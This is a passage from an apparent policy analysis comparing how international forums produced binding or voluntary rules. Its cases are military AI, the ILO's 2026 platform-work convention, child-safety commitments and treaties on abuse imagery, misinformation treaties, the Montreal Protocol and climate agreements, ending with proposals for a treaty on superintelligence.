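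The General Assembly could avoid this problem, because it can start treaty negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Japan has defended the consensus forum for this reason. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones and stressed that states with advanced technology must take part. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. This is a serious objection to a treaty that only willing states join. But twelve years of talks that included most of these powers have not restricted their weapons either, and a treaty might at least stop other countries from buying or making the weapons it banned.

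### Voluntary texts on military AI

Governments have also tried broader agendas that cover all military uses of AI, including intelligence, logistics and advice to commanders. The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The first summit produced a short "call to action" that both the United States and China endorsed. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries supported but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, while the United States and China both declined.

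As at the civilian AI summits, no state could veto these texts, so the consensus rule cannot explain why they are voluntary. Their organisers made them voluntary to attract the military powers, but by 2026 this was not enough to attract them.

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the time of the first REAIM summit. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but neither China nor Russia has. States that endorse it say they will review new weapons for compliance with the law, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, though the declaration bans nothing. The first version, from February 2023, also said humans should keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this sentence when it revised the text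 that November.

### The United States and China

A year later, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The forum could hardly have been narrower, with one topic and only the two leading AI powers taking part, so no third country could object. Yet it produced only a sentence in each government's account of the meeting, with no treaty and no means of verification. The statement was also shallow, since neither government had proposed to hand that decision to a machine.

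Official talks on AI then stalled. The two governments had held one round in Geneva in May 2024, which Ryan Hass, a former US official, called "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). According to Hass, the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. They did not schedule a second round after Donald Trump returned to office.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He used the word loosely to mean a way of proceeding, not a treaty. The topic suits both governments because they both fear terrorists and criminals with advanced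 AI, and a protocol limited to non-state actors would leave their own armed forces free to use the same models.

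## Labour, child safety and misinformation taken one at a time

Autonomous weapons are an unusually hard topic because the states that build them have military reasons to refuse limits. Labour, child safety and misinformation are civilian topics that AI forums with wide agendas usually list together. Governments have also negotiated on each of them elsewhere, with very different results. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted a treaty on platform work that includes rules on automated management. Two other treaties cover many AI-generated images of child abuse. The main binding precedent on misinformation dates from 1936.

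| Text | Exempt | Decision rule | Leading powers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO platform work convention, 2026 | Employers that are not platforms | Two-thirds vote | China voted for, the US against | Treaty, not in force |
| G7 call on minors, 2026 | Whatever national law leaves out | Agreement of all seven | US joined; China is not a member | Voluntary |
| Lanzarote Convention, 2007 | Some synthetic images, if a state so chooses | Two-thirds vote possible | Neither has joined | In force since 2010 |
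| UN Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | Some synthetic images, if a state so chooses | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | China signed in Hanoi, the US did not | Treaty, not in force |
| Broadcasting convention, 1936 | Print and film | Open to willing states | US stayed out | In force since 1938, but little used |

### How the ILO makes a convention

Employer and worker delegates vote alongside governments at the ILO's annual conference. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), each member state sends two government delegates, one delegate for employers and one for workers. All four vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. The conference decides whether a text should be a binding convention or a non-binding recommendation. Adopting either requires two-thirds of the votes cast.

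This rule makes it hard for any one group to block a text. If every delegate voted, employers would hold a quarter of the votes and would need about one in six government delegates to join them to stop a convention. A single government has two votes out of several hundred, and two-thirds of the conference can override its objection to an agenda item.

Adoption also obliges every member, including those that voted no, to put the new convention before its parliament or other competent authority within a year, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances. The parliament may reject it, but the government must then report on its law and practice when the ILO asks, and explain what prevents ratification. None of the AI forums described so far requires a state that opposed a text to reconsider it.

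### The vote on platform work

The ILO's Governing Body put platform work on the agenda in 2023, which led to negotiations in 2025 and 2026. Platform work is work that people get through apps and websites, such as taxi driving, food delivery and data labelling. In 2025 the employers' group and the representatives of the United States, Britain, Japan, China and India opposed making a convention with an accompanying recommendation, according to *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*, an article in People's Democracy, an Indian communist party's weekly. Their opposition would have blocked the proposal in a forum that requires consensus, but the ILO conference held a recorded vote and went ahead.

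Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the conference adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The totals count individual delegates rather than countries. China and Japan voted in favour this time, while Britain and India abstained, according to Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters. The United States and New Zealand voted against. Lorenzo Riboni, the US representative, objected to a prescriptive binding convention in a fast-changing part of the economy, and the United States has objected on similar grounds over autonomous weapons.

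Only eight votes were cast against the convention, some of them by governments, so the employers did not vote against it as a bloc. A private bargain probably helped prevent that. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) reports that several of the most disputed articles, including two on automated systems and one on closing workers' accounts, came from closed-door talks between the employers' and workers' spokespersons.

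The conference ran out of time to finish the voluntary recommendation, which would have given governments more detailed guidance. The ILO therefore produced only the binding text, whereas international forums on AI usually produce only voluntary ones.

### What the convention requires of automated management

De Stefano, a law professor, considers it the first binding international labour instrument with express rights concerning automated systems at work. According to the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a state that ratifies must:

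- require platforms to tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work, and how far those systems affect their conditions;
- take appropriate measures to ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly, consistently with fundamental rights such as collective bargaining and freedom from discrimination;
- take appropriate measures so that workers can request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work, and "as appropriate" a review of decisions to withhold pay, suspend an account or dismiss them;
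- take appropriate measures to prohibit platforms from closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

Suppose a delivery company's software closes a rider's account overnight because it suspects fraud. Under the convention, the rider could ask for a written explanation and a review, whether or not the law classes the rider as an employee. The convention also requires platforms to have "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano reads this as a right to a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision, because software rechecking its own output would rely on the same data and logic. This reading is sensible, but De Stefano assisted the workers' group in the negotiations, and a government could argue that the wording requires much less.

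Ten of the convention's articles use the phrase "appropriate measures", which leaves much to national law, as the Council of Europe's AI convention also does. The duty to inform workers is firmer, because each member "shall require" it. A state may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where they pose special problems, but it must consult employers and workers and give its reasons to the ILO.

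The convention applies only to platforms. It does not cover a warehouse that ranks its staff with AI, a bank that screens job applicants with AI, or an employer that replaces its staff with software. The Paris summit's voluntary track on the future of work covered much more of AI's effect on work. The convention still deals with pay, safety, harassment, social security, personal data and the treatment of migrants, so even a "single-topic" treaty can involve bargaining over many issues.

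No state appears to have ratified the convention yet. Unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it in September 2026, according to *Mauritius*, a news item from the global union federation BWI. The convention will take effect twelve months after two members register their ratifications.

Unions, employers and other member states can bring complaints against a state that breaks an ILO convention it has ratified, though the ILO cannot fine it. Under the ILO constitution, these complaints can lead to a commission of inquiry, and a government that rejects the commission's findings can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. If a state still does not comply, the Governing Body can recommend action to the International Labour Conference, as it did in 2000 over forced labour in Myanmar. States have delegated far more authority here than in any of the AI-specific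 texts.

### Voluntary promises on child safety

The most recent promises about children and AI are voluntary. On 17 June 2026, at their summit in Evian, the G7 leaders issued a call on the safety of minors online, which Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported. The leaders asked companies to make conversational AI safer for children through default settings, parental controls and age checks. They also said they were committed to prohibiting the generation, manipulation and distribution of child sexual abuse material, explicitly including deepfakes.

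The leaders called this prohibition a "non-negotiable principle", but the commitment applies "in accordance with national circumstances and legal frameworks". A country whose law does not ban some synthetic images could therefore leave them legal without breaking its promise. The call says that companies "must" detect and remove abuse material but sets no penalty for those that do not.

A shorter agenda did not lead the G7 to adopt binding law. Just before the summit ended, *Gen Z and Gen AI* (Warren, 2026) suggested that President Emmanuel Macron might want to focus on fewer issues than the G7 typically does. The Canadian news outlet CP24 (2026) reported that the group's digital ministers had reached a deal in May that included child protection. The United States took part, although it had refused to endorse the Paris statement a year earlier. Focusing on children may have helped France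 get American agreement, but the May deal also covered AI safety and energy use.

Warren's organisation, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, scores whether members keep a selection of their summit promises. It usually publishes final scores shortly before the next summit, so the final score for Evian is not due until 2027. A good score would be weak evidence of depth, because a promise limited by national law is easy to keep. The leaders also asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026.

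UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, proposed something more specific on 6 July. The AI Child Safety Pledge would have three rules for any AI system that a child can reach:

1. Companies would not deploy it without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight.
2. Companies would not let it generate sexual images of children, and would detect, report and remove such images.
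3. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would stop and connect the child to human support.

These rules are more demanding than the G7's call. A company could not meet the first just by adding parental controls. But Guterres only proposed them in a speech, and he named no body to check compliance. Within days, a coalition on children's rights and AI launched in Geneva, and its members promised to involve children in designing and overseeing AI (UN News, 2026). The coalition treats this as a legal obligation under children's right to be heard, which comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The convention binds every UN member except the United States, but its duties fall on governments, and a company does not take them on by making a promise to the coalition.

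### Treaties that cover AI-generated abuse images

Two treaties go further than these promises on child sexual abuse material. The Council of Europe opened the Lanzarote Convention for signature in 2007, and all 46 member states have ratified it, as have Russia and Tunisia. They must criminalise producing, distributing or possessing material that visually depicts a child in "real or simulated sexually explicit conduct". This definition does not depend on how the picture was made, although the drafters were not thinking of image generators.

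The UN Convention against Cybercrime has a similar article, which requires parties to criminalise producing, distributing, accessing, possessing and financing child sexual abuse material through computer systems. Visual material counts whether the sexual activity is real or simulated, and states may also include text and sound.

Both treaties cover a photograph of a real child that someone has altered with AI to show abuse. They are weaker on a realistic image of a child who does not exist. Under the Lanzarote Convention, a state may reserve the right not to criminalise producing or possessing such an image, but it must still criminalise distributing it. The UN convention lets a state limit the whole definition to material that depicts an existing person, in which case the state would not have to criminalise distributing a wholly synthetic image either.

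The option reflects a disagreement over synthetic images. Supporters of a complete ban argue that these images can feed demand for abuse, help offenders groom children, and make it harder for police to find real victims. Opponents say the law should punish harm to actual children. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images partly because nobody had abused a child to make them. Agreement is therefore nearly complete on images of real children but weaker on synthetic ones, which AI has made the easiest to produce.

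The UN convention is not yet in force. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office. It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In April 2026 Vietnam became only the third state to ratify it, according to Việt Nam News. States are still arguing about how to run the conference that will review the convention. In January 2026 they failed to agree on the role of campaign groups and other outside observers (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*).

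The UN convention also has a wide scope, although its article on child abuse is narrow. Its nine chapters cover hacking, fraud, grooming and money laundering, and it requires states to share electronic evidence of serious crimes, whether or not they involve computers.

Neither treaty would do most of what Guterres proposed. Both require states to criminalise certain acts, but neither requires companies to test whether a chatbot is safe for children or to interrupt a conversation about self-harm. The binding texts cover less conduct than the voluntary ones, and only the part on which governments already agreed.

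### Why misinformation has few binding rules

Forums with a broad scope often mention false information but propose little about it. In Geneva, Guterres warned that "a machine-enabled lie can now persuade as effectively as the truth", but none of the four priorities that followed included a rule on false information. The G7's call on minors supports industry's efforts to show where images and other content come from, but does not address whether the content is true.

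States disagree about that question for two main reasons. The first is free expression. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 parties, lets governments restrict speech for purposes such as public order and the rights of others, but it does not list falsehood alone as a ground. The United States goes further in protecting speech. When it ratified the covenant, it refused any duty to restrict speech that its constitution protects, even though the covenant requires states to prohibit propaganda for war.

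The other reason is that somebody has to decide what is false. If a fabricated recording in which a candidate appears to admit to fraud spreads two days before an election, a quick ruling might stop it from deciding the result. But the officials making the ruling may work for the candidate's opponent, and the same power would let them suppress a genuine recording. Governments that trust their own courts with this power may not trust another country's ministry with it.

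The League of Nations nevertheless produced a treaty on the subject, the International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace, which states concluded in Geneva in September 1936. It required its parties to stop broadcasts that incited war or urged people in another country to disorder, as well as broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements the broadcaster knew, or ought to have known, were incorrect. Stations had to correct such statements as soon as possible.

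The treaty was narrow, binding and fairly precise, and it took effect in 1938. But Germany, Italy and Japan stayed out, so it did not restrain the governments whose propaganda most alarmed its supporters. The Soviet Union signed but did not ratify until the 1980s, the same decade in which France, the Netherlands, Britain and Australia withdrew. The treaty is still formally in force among the remaining parties but has had little practical influence.

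Radio in 1936 was also easier to regulate than the internet. Countries had few stations, which the state often owned or licensed, so a government that promised to correct a broadcast could usually do it. A government today would have to make the same promise about posts by millions of people, many of them on foreign platforms.

A later UN treaty, the Convention on the International Right of Correction, was designed to avoid judging the truth. Under the convention, in force since 1962, a state that considers a foreign news report false and harmful can send its own version to the government of the country concerned. That government must pass it on to the press, but newspapers don't have to print it. Despite these modest obligations, the treaty has fewer than twenty parties.

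### Scope, procedure and prior agreement

These cases suggest three reasons why some topics led to law: a narrow agenda, a procedure for making treaties, or prior agreement that the conduct was wrong. A narrow agenda explains the least, because the G7's call dealt only with minors online and was voluntary, while the much broader cybercrime convention is a treaty.

The cybercrime negotiations allow a better test of prior agreement, because states considered different kinds of content in the same forum under the same rules. They could vote by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. All of them wanted some rule against child abuse material, and it got its own article. Russia's 2021 draft had also included crimes of extremism, and in 2023 China proposed a crime of spreading false information online, but the final text contains neither. Disagreement about the conduct, unlike scope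 or procedure, can explain why only the child abuse provision was included.

That disagreement may return. In January 2027 governments will meet to consider negotiating a protocol to the convention. Propp (2026) warns in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that this is another opening for Russia's "information control agenda". The convention needs at least 60 parties before they can adopt a protocol, so a new crime of this kind is not imminent.

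The ILO's conference adopted a convention on platform work in 2026, a year after several of the largest economies opposed one. A standing procedure allowed negotiations to start without prior agreement, and because the conference decides by vote, the objectors could not stop them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also has a standing procedure, but it requires consensus, and the objectors prevailed. A treaty-making procedure therefore helps most when it does not give every state a veto.

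A vote cannot make states ratify, though, so agreement still matters. All 187 ILO members, including the United States and China, have ratified its 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour, such as slavery and prostitution. Its 1996 convention on people who work from home has fewer than twenty ratifications. Each convention covers a single subject and went through the same two-thirds procedure. Few governments would defend child slavery, but many see no need to treat home workers the same as other employees. The platform work convention passed by a huge majority, but its subject is closer to home work than to child slavery, so it may also get few ratifications.

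## Ozone and climate: a narrow protocol and a wide convention

People who want narrow treaties often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Oxford memo on the AI summits used it as a model. Every UN member state has joined the protocol, and its members have ended almost all production of the chemicals it originally covered. The UN climate treaties cover a far wider range of activities and have fallen much further short of their goals.

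Narrow scope explains only part of this difference. The ozone treaty also cost far less to comply with and gave states strong reasons to join. Its scope later widened as its members added many more chemicals, including some that harm the climate but not the ozone layer.

### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy this ozone. Governments responded in March 1985 with the Vienna Convention, a framework convention like the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) requires parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment, cooperate on research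 and share information, but it does not limit any chemical.

Thirty months after the Vienna Convention, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which covered the same subject but required specific cuts. Both treaties were binding and narrow, but the convention was shallow and the protocol was deep. One reason for the change was that in May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments also did not wait for the convention to take effect in 1988. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had instructions to organise a conference on CFCs within months of the Vienna meeting.

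Fifty-five states and the European Economic Community took part in that conference, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). Their protocol listed eight chemicals: five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Each party had to:

- freeze its production and consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989;
- cut them to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998;
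- freeze halons at 1986 levels from 1992.

The limits apply to a weighted total for each group of chemicals. CFC-11 has a weight of 1.0, and CFC-113, which damages ozone less, has a weight of 0.8. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 would have a baseline of 140 weighted tonnes. A 50% cut would limit it to 70, and it could choose how to divide the cut between the two. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from factory and customs records.

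The protocol allows no reservations, so a state cannot join and opt out of part of it, but it did include some concessions. A country could count factories it was already building if its national legislation had authorised them before 1987, which suited the Soviet Union's five-year plan. Later versions exempt uses that the parties agree are essential, and chemicals used up entirely in making other chemicals.

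### Trade limits, delayed duties and funding

A country outside the treaty could have gained by making CFCs for everyone else. To prevent this, the protocol required parties to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of its entry into force. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract CFC exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. The parties could exempt a non-party from the import ban if it met all the controls.

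These rules made the treaty more attractive as more states joined. Suppose that staying out saves a country 2 but costs it 0.1 in lost trade for each member state. With ten members, the country loses 1 in trade and is still better off outside. With thirty, it loses 3 and should join. To ensure that the treaty started with a large membership, the negotiators required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986.

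Poorer countries had used few CFCs and needed refrigerators. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each control by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. In the 1987 text, the parties also promised to "facilitate" aid, but they created no fund. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay to comply. Through this issue linkage, poorer countries accepted limits on chemicals in return for money and technology.

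Contributions to the fund had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. The parties still bargain hard over contributions. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

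### Cuts that tighten without new ratification

The protocol also lets its parties tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote if that fails. In 1987 the states in that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. The current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) instead requires majorities among both developing and developed countries. An adjustment normally binds all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after they receive notice of it.

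The parties used this power quickly. The 1987 text would have let rich countries produce CFCs at 80% of the 1986 level until mid-1998. An early adjustment, included in a treaty compendium from the US Marine Mammal Commission, brought the 50% limit forward to 1995. Another lowered the limit to 25% from 1994 and to zero from 1996. A government that had ratified a treaty to halve its CFCs therefore had to end production, apart from the exemptions, without another vote in its parliament.

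Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment. The parties can adopt one by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but it binds only the states that ratify it. States thus gave up their veto over how fast to cut the chemicals they had already agreed to control, but each still decides which new ones to accept.

### How far the protocol changed what states did

The ozone treaties have 198 parties, including the EU. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, world production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 80,000 in 2006 and 23,000 in 2016, a drop of 98% in thirty years. The Ozone Secretariat expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep complying.

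Production might have fallen without a treaty, though probably not by this much. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the early cuts were roughly what countries would have made voluntarily, so the protocol partly codified them. Their argument is much weaker for the complete end to CFC production in 1996 and for the later cuts in developing countries, many of which relied on the fund.

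Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen unexpectedly, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. A similar dispute continues over HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because the atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions would produce.

### Why the United States wanted an ozone treaty

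The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in long-term benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States acted alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. These figures depend on assumptions about the distant future and the value of a life, but even benefits one-fiftieth as large would have exceeded the costs.

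Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, used this comparison to explain why the United States supported the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate. Sunstein noted that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States, whatever other nations did. Under Kyoto, the United States would have borne large costs, while much of the benefit would have gone to other countries and later generations.

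Britain's position supports the view that national interests mattered more than the agenda. According to *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2011), the United States led the push for ozone controls and generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant about ozone controls and supported limits on greenhouse gases. The two governments took opposite positions in each negotiation even though they faced the same list of topics.

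Two features of the industry kept costs low. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter, so governments had few firms to regulate. Substitutes were available for spray cans and within reach for most refrigerators, although some were not ready when governments signed the protocol. The companies that made CFCs could also sell the substitutes. DuPont resisted regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

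Sunstein's critics doubted that national totals of costs and benefits could explain so much. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw said the comparison played down differences between the two problems. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commentary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that national totals are a poor guide to what the US government will do, because a policy can benefit the country as a whole and still fail if the costs fall on a few well-organised industries. This objection strengthens the point about substitutes, because the companies with the most to lose from an ozone treaty also had substitutes to sell.

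Favourable costs gave the United States its own reason to start the treaty, but they cannot explain why nearly two hundred states joined. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), put more weight on the treaty's design. Trade restrictions made staying out costly and the fund made joining affordable, so compliance became worthwhile even for countries that had little to gain from a thicker ozone layer.

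### From eight chemicals to climate change

The list of controlled chemicals soon grew. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* now has separate articles on industrial solvents, methyl bromide (which farmers used to kill pests in soil), and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early replacement for CFCs. By 2014 the treaty controlled 96 ozone-depleting substances, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol celebrates landmark achievement*. Each new group of chemicals brought in other industries, but the treaty remained binding, and every party except one has ratified all four amendments adopted in the 1990s.

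In October 2016, after seven years of negotiations, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the protocol. HFCs had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but many of them warm the planet thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The legal justification given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) is the Vienna Convention's duty to protect people and the environment, which includes considering changes in climate. The convention's broad wording, which had required little in 1985, made the protocol easier to extend thirty years later.

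Most rich countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Developing countries have until 2045 or 2047, depending on their group. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, although the last group of countries faces no limits until 2028. The Ozone Secretariat projects that the schedule will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

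The Montreal Protocol's history is better evidence for starting with a narrow treaty than for keeping it narrow. By 2016 governments already had a working fund, expert panels, and decades of experience with the same industries, so they could add a new subject without creating any of these.

### The climate convention, Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators also began with a framework convention. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" human interference in the climate system, according to *UN Climate Talks*, the Council on Foreign Relations' timeline of the negotiations. The convention requires its parties to report their emissions and to have policies on climate change, but it doesn't require them to cut emissions by a set amount. Governments tried different ways of adding binding cuts in two later treaties.

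| | Montreal, 1987 | Climate convention, 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | Eight chemicals, later over 100 | Emissions, adaptation, finance and technology | Six gases or groups of gases | Emissions, adaptation, finance and technology |
| Exempt | Essential uses; delays for poorer states | No binding cuts for anyone | Developing countries had no targets | Each state chooses its own target |
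| Decision rule | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Consensus in practice | Consensus in practice | Consensus in practice |
| Leading powers | US and China both joined | Both joined; US exit due in 2027 | US never ratified; China had no target | China is a party; US left in 2026 |
| Legal force and depth | Binding and deep | Binding but shallow | Binding targets for some states | Binding procedures, non-binding targets |

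The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialised countries, which had to bring their combined emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada later withdrew, and Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting targets for that period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

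Governments gave up binding targets in the Paris Agreement to include everyone. Each party must prepare a national target, pursue policies that aim to achieve it, submit a new target every five years and report on its progress. A party that misses its target does not break the agreement. The wording could also decide who joined. In the last hours of the Paris conference, the United States insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, because a new binding target might have needed the Senate's approval.

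By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted new targets, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate conference. The draft puts expected warming at around 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the Paris Agreement. Part of this drop comes from cheaper solar power and batteries, so it overstates what the treaty achieved. The projected 2.6°C is also far above the agreement's goal of well below 2°C.

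Voluntary targets did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement either. It left on 27 January 2026, five years after rejoining, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. A month later it gave notice that it would leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027, according to a United Nations notice titled *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that no other country has ever announced its withdrawal from the convention, which the United States had been the first industrialised country to ratify.

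### How much of the difference scope explains

The Montreal Protocol covers more than a hundred chemicals and Kyoto only six gases or groups of gases, but climate negotiations are harder because carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy. A government could restrict CFCs by dealing with a few chemical companies and their customers, while deep cuts in carbon dioxide affect how people heat their homes, travel and generate electricity. The difficulty is partly due to scope, since more industries means more objections, but cost matters at least as much. A treaty on coal power alone would have a shorter agenda than Montreal's and would still meet fierce resistance.

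Kyoto and Paris belong to the same convention and deal with the same problem, but governments made the targets binding in Kyoto and non-binding in Paris. The change followed disputes over which countries would have to act. The ozone and climate regimes also differ in their decision rules. Parties to the climate convention have never agreed on general voting rules, so they normally decide by consensus, while a state that holds out against an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol knows it could be outvoted.

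HFCs allow a closer comparison because governments have dealt with the same gases in both regimes. Kyoto included HFCs in its group of six gases, but a country could meet its target by cutting only carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment set a binding schedule specifically for HFCs. The United States never ratified Kyoto, but it ratified Kigali in 2022 with the votes of 69 senators and the support of American manufacturers. This is good evidence for negotiating a manageable part of a large problem separately. But HFCs also had substitutes, a fund and an established treaty, so the narrower agenda does not fully explain Kigali's success. The Ozone Secretariat adds that limits on production and consumption suited these gases better than the climate regime's limits on emissions.

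In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) made a general case for such smaller agreements. They argued that a comprehensive climate regime was unlikely to succeed and that governments were already relying on a "regime complex", a loose collection of separate arrangements. In a lecture the same year, Keohane said these included UN treaties, deals between pairs of countries such as Norway and Indonesia, and development bank funds. In such a system, different groups of states can move at different speeds, and a failure on forests need not delay progress on technology.

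For Keohane and Victor, a loose system is better only if its parts are coherent, effective and accountable. Splitting a problem also removes chances for issue linkage, such as exchanging finance for emissions cuts. The easiest parts may get treaties while the most harmful ones do not.

Narrow climate agreements have had mixed results since 2010. The Global Methane Pledge of 2021 covers a single gas and has about 160 participants but, unlike the Kigali Amendment, it is voluntary. Governments also negotiated binding rules on ship emissions in a specialised UN agency that can decide by vote. In October 2025, under heavy American pressure, they voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The narrow topic and the voting rule were not enough to secure a deal that a leading power was determined to stop.

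### Proposals for a narrow treaty on advanced AI

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would set binding rules for a single AI issue, separately from the wider debate. Most concern superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities in almost every field.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation developers could use to train a model, restrict dangerous research, and track AI chips to check compliance. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, also calls on governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for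 another warning.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) focus on how companies develop and release advanced AI, and argue that governments can constrain this process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. By contrast, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and groups signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits covering several dangers.

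World leaders have begun to discuss the subject but have not adopted any of these plans. At the UN in September 2026, some called for slowing the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions.

The table compares the conditions that helped the ozone treaty with those facing an agreement on advanced AI.

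| Condition | Ozone treaty | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | Largely holds |
| Substitutes | Ready or within reach for most uses | Disputed |
| Clear gain for the US from acting alone | Yes, by a wide margin | Does not hold |
| Independent measurement | Factory records and air samples | Partly holds |
| Trade pressure on outsiders | Import bans and export rules | Partly holds |
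| An existing framework and fund | Framework from 1985, fund from 1990 | Does not hold |

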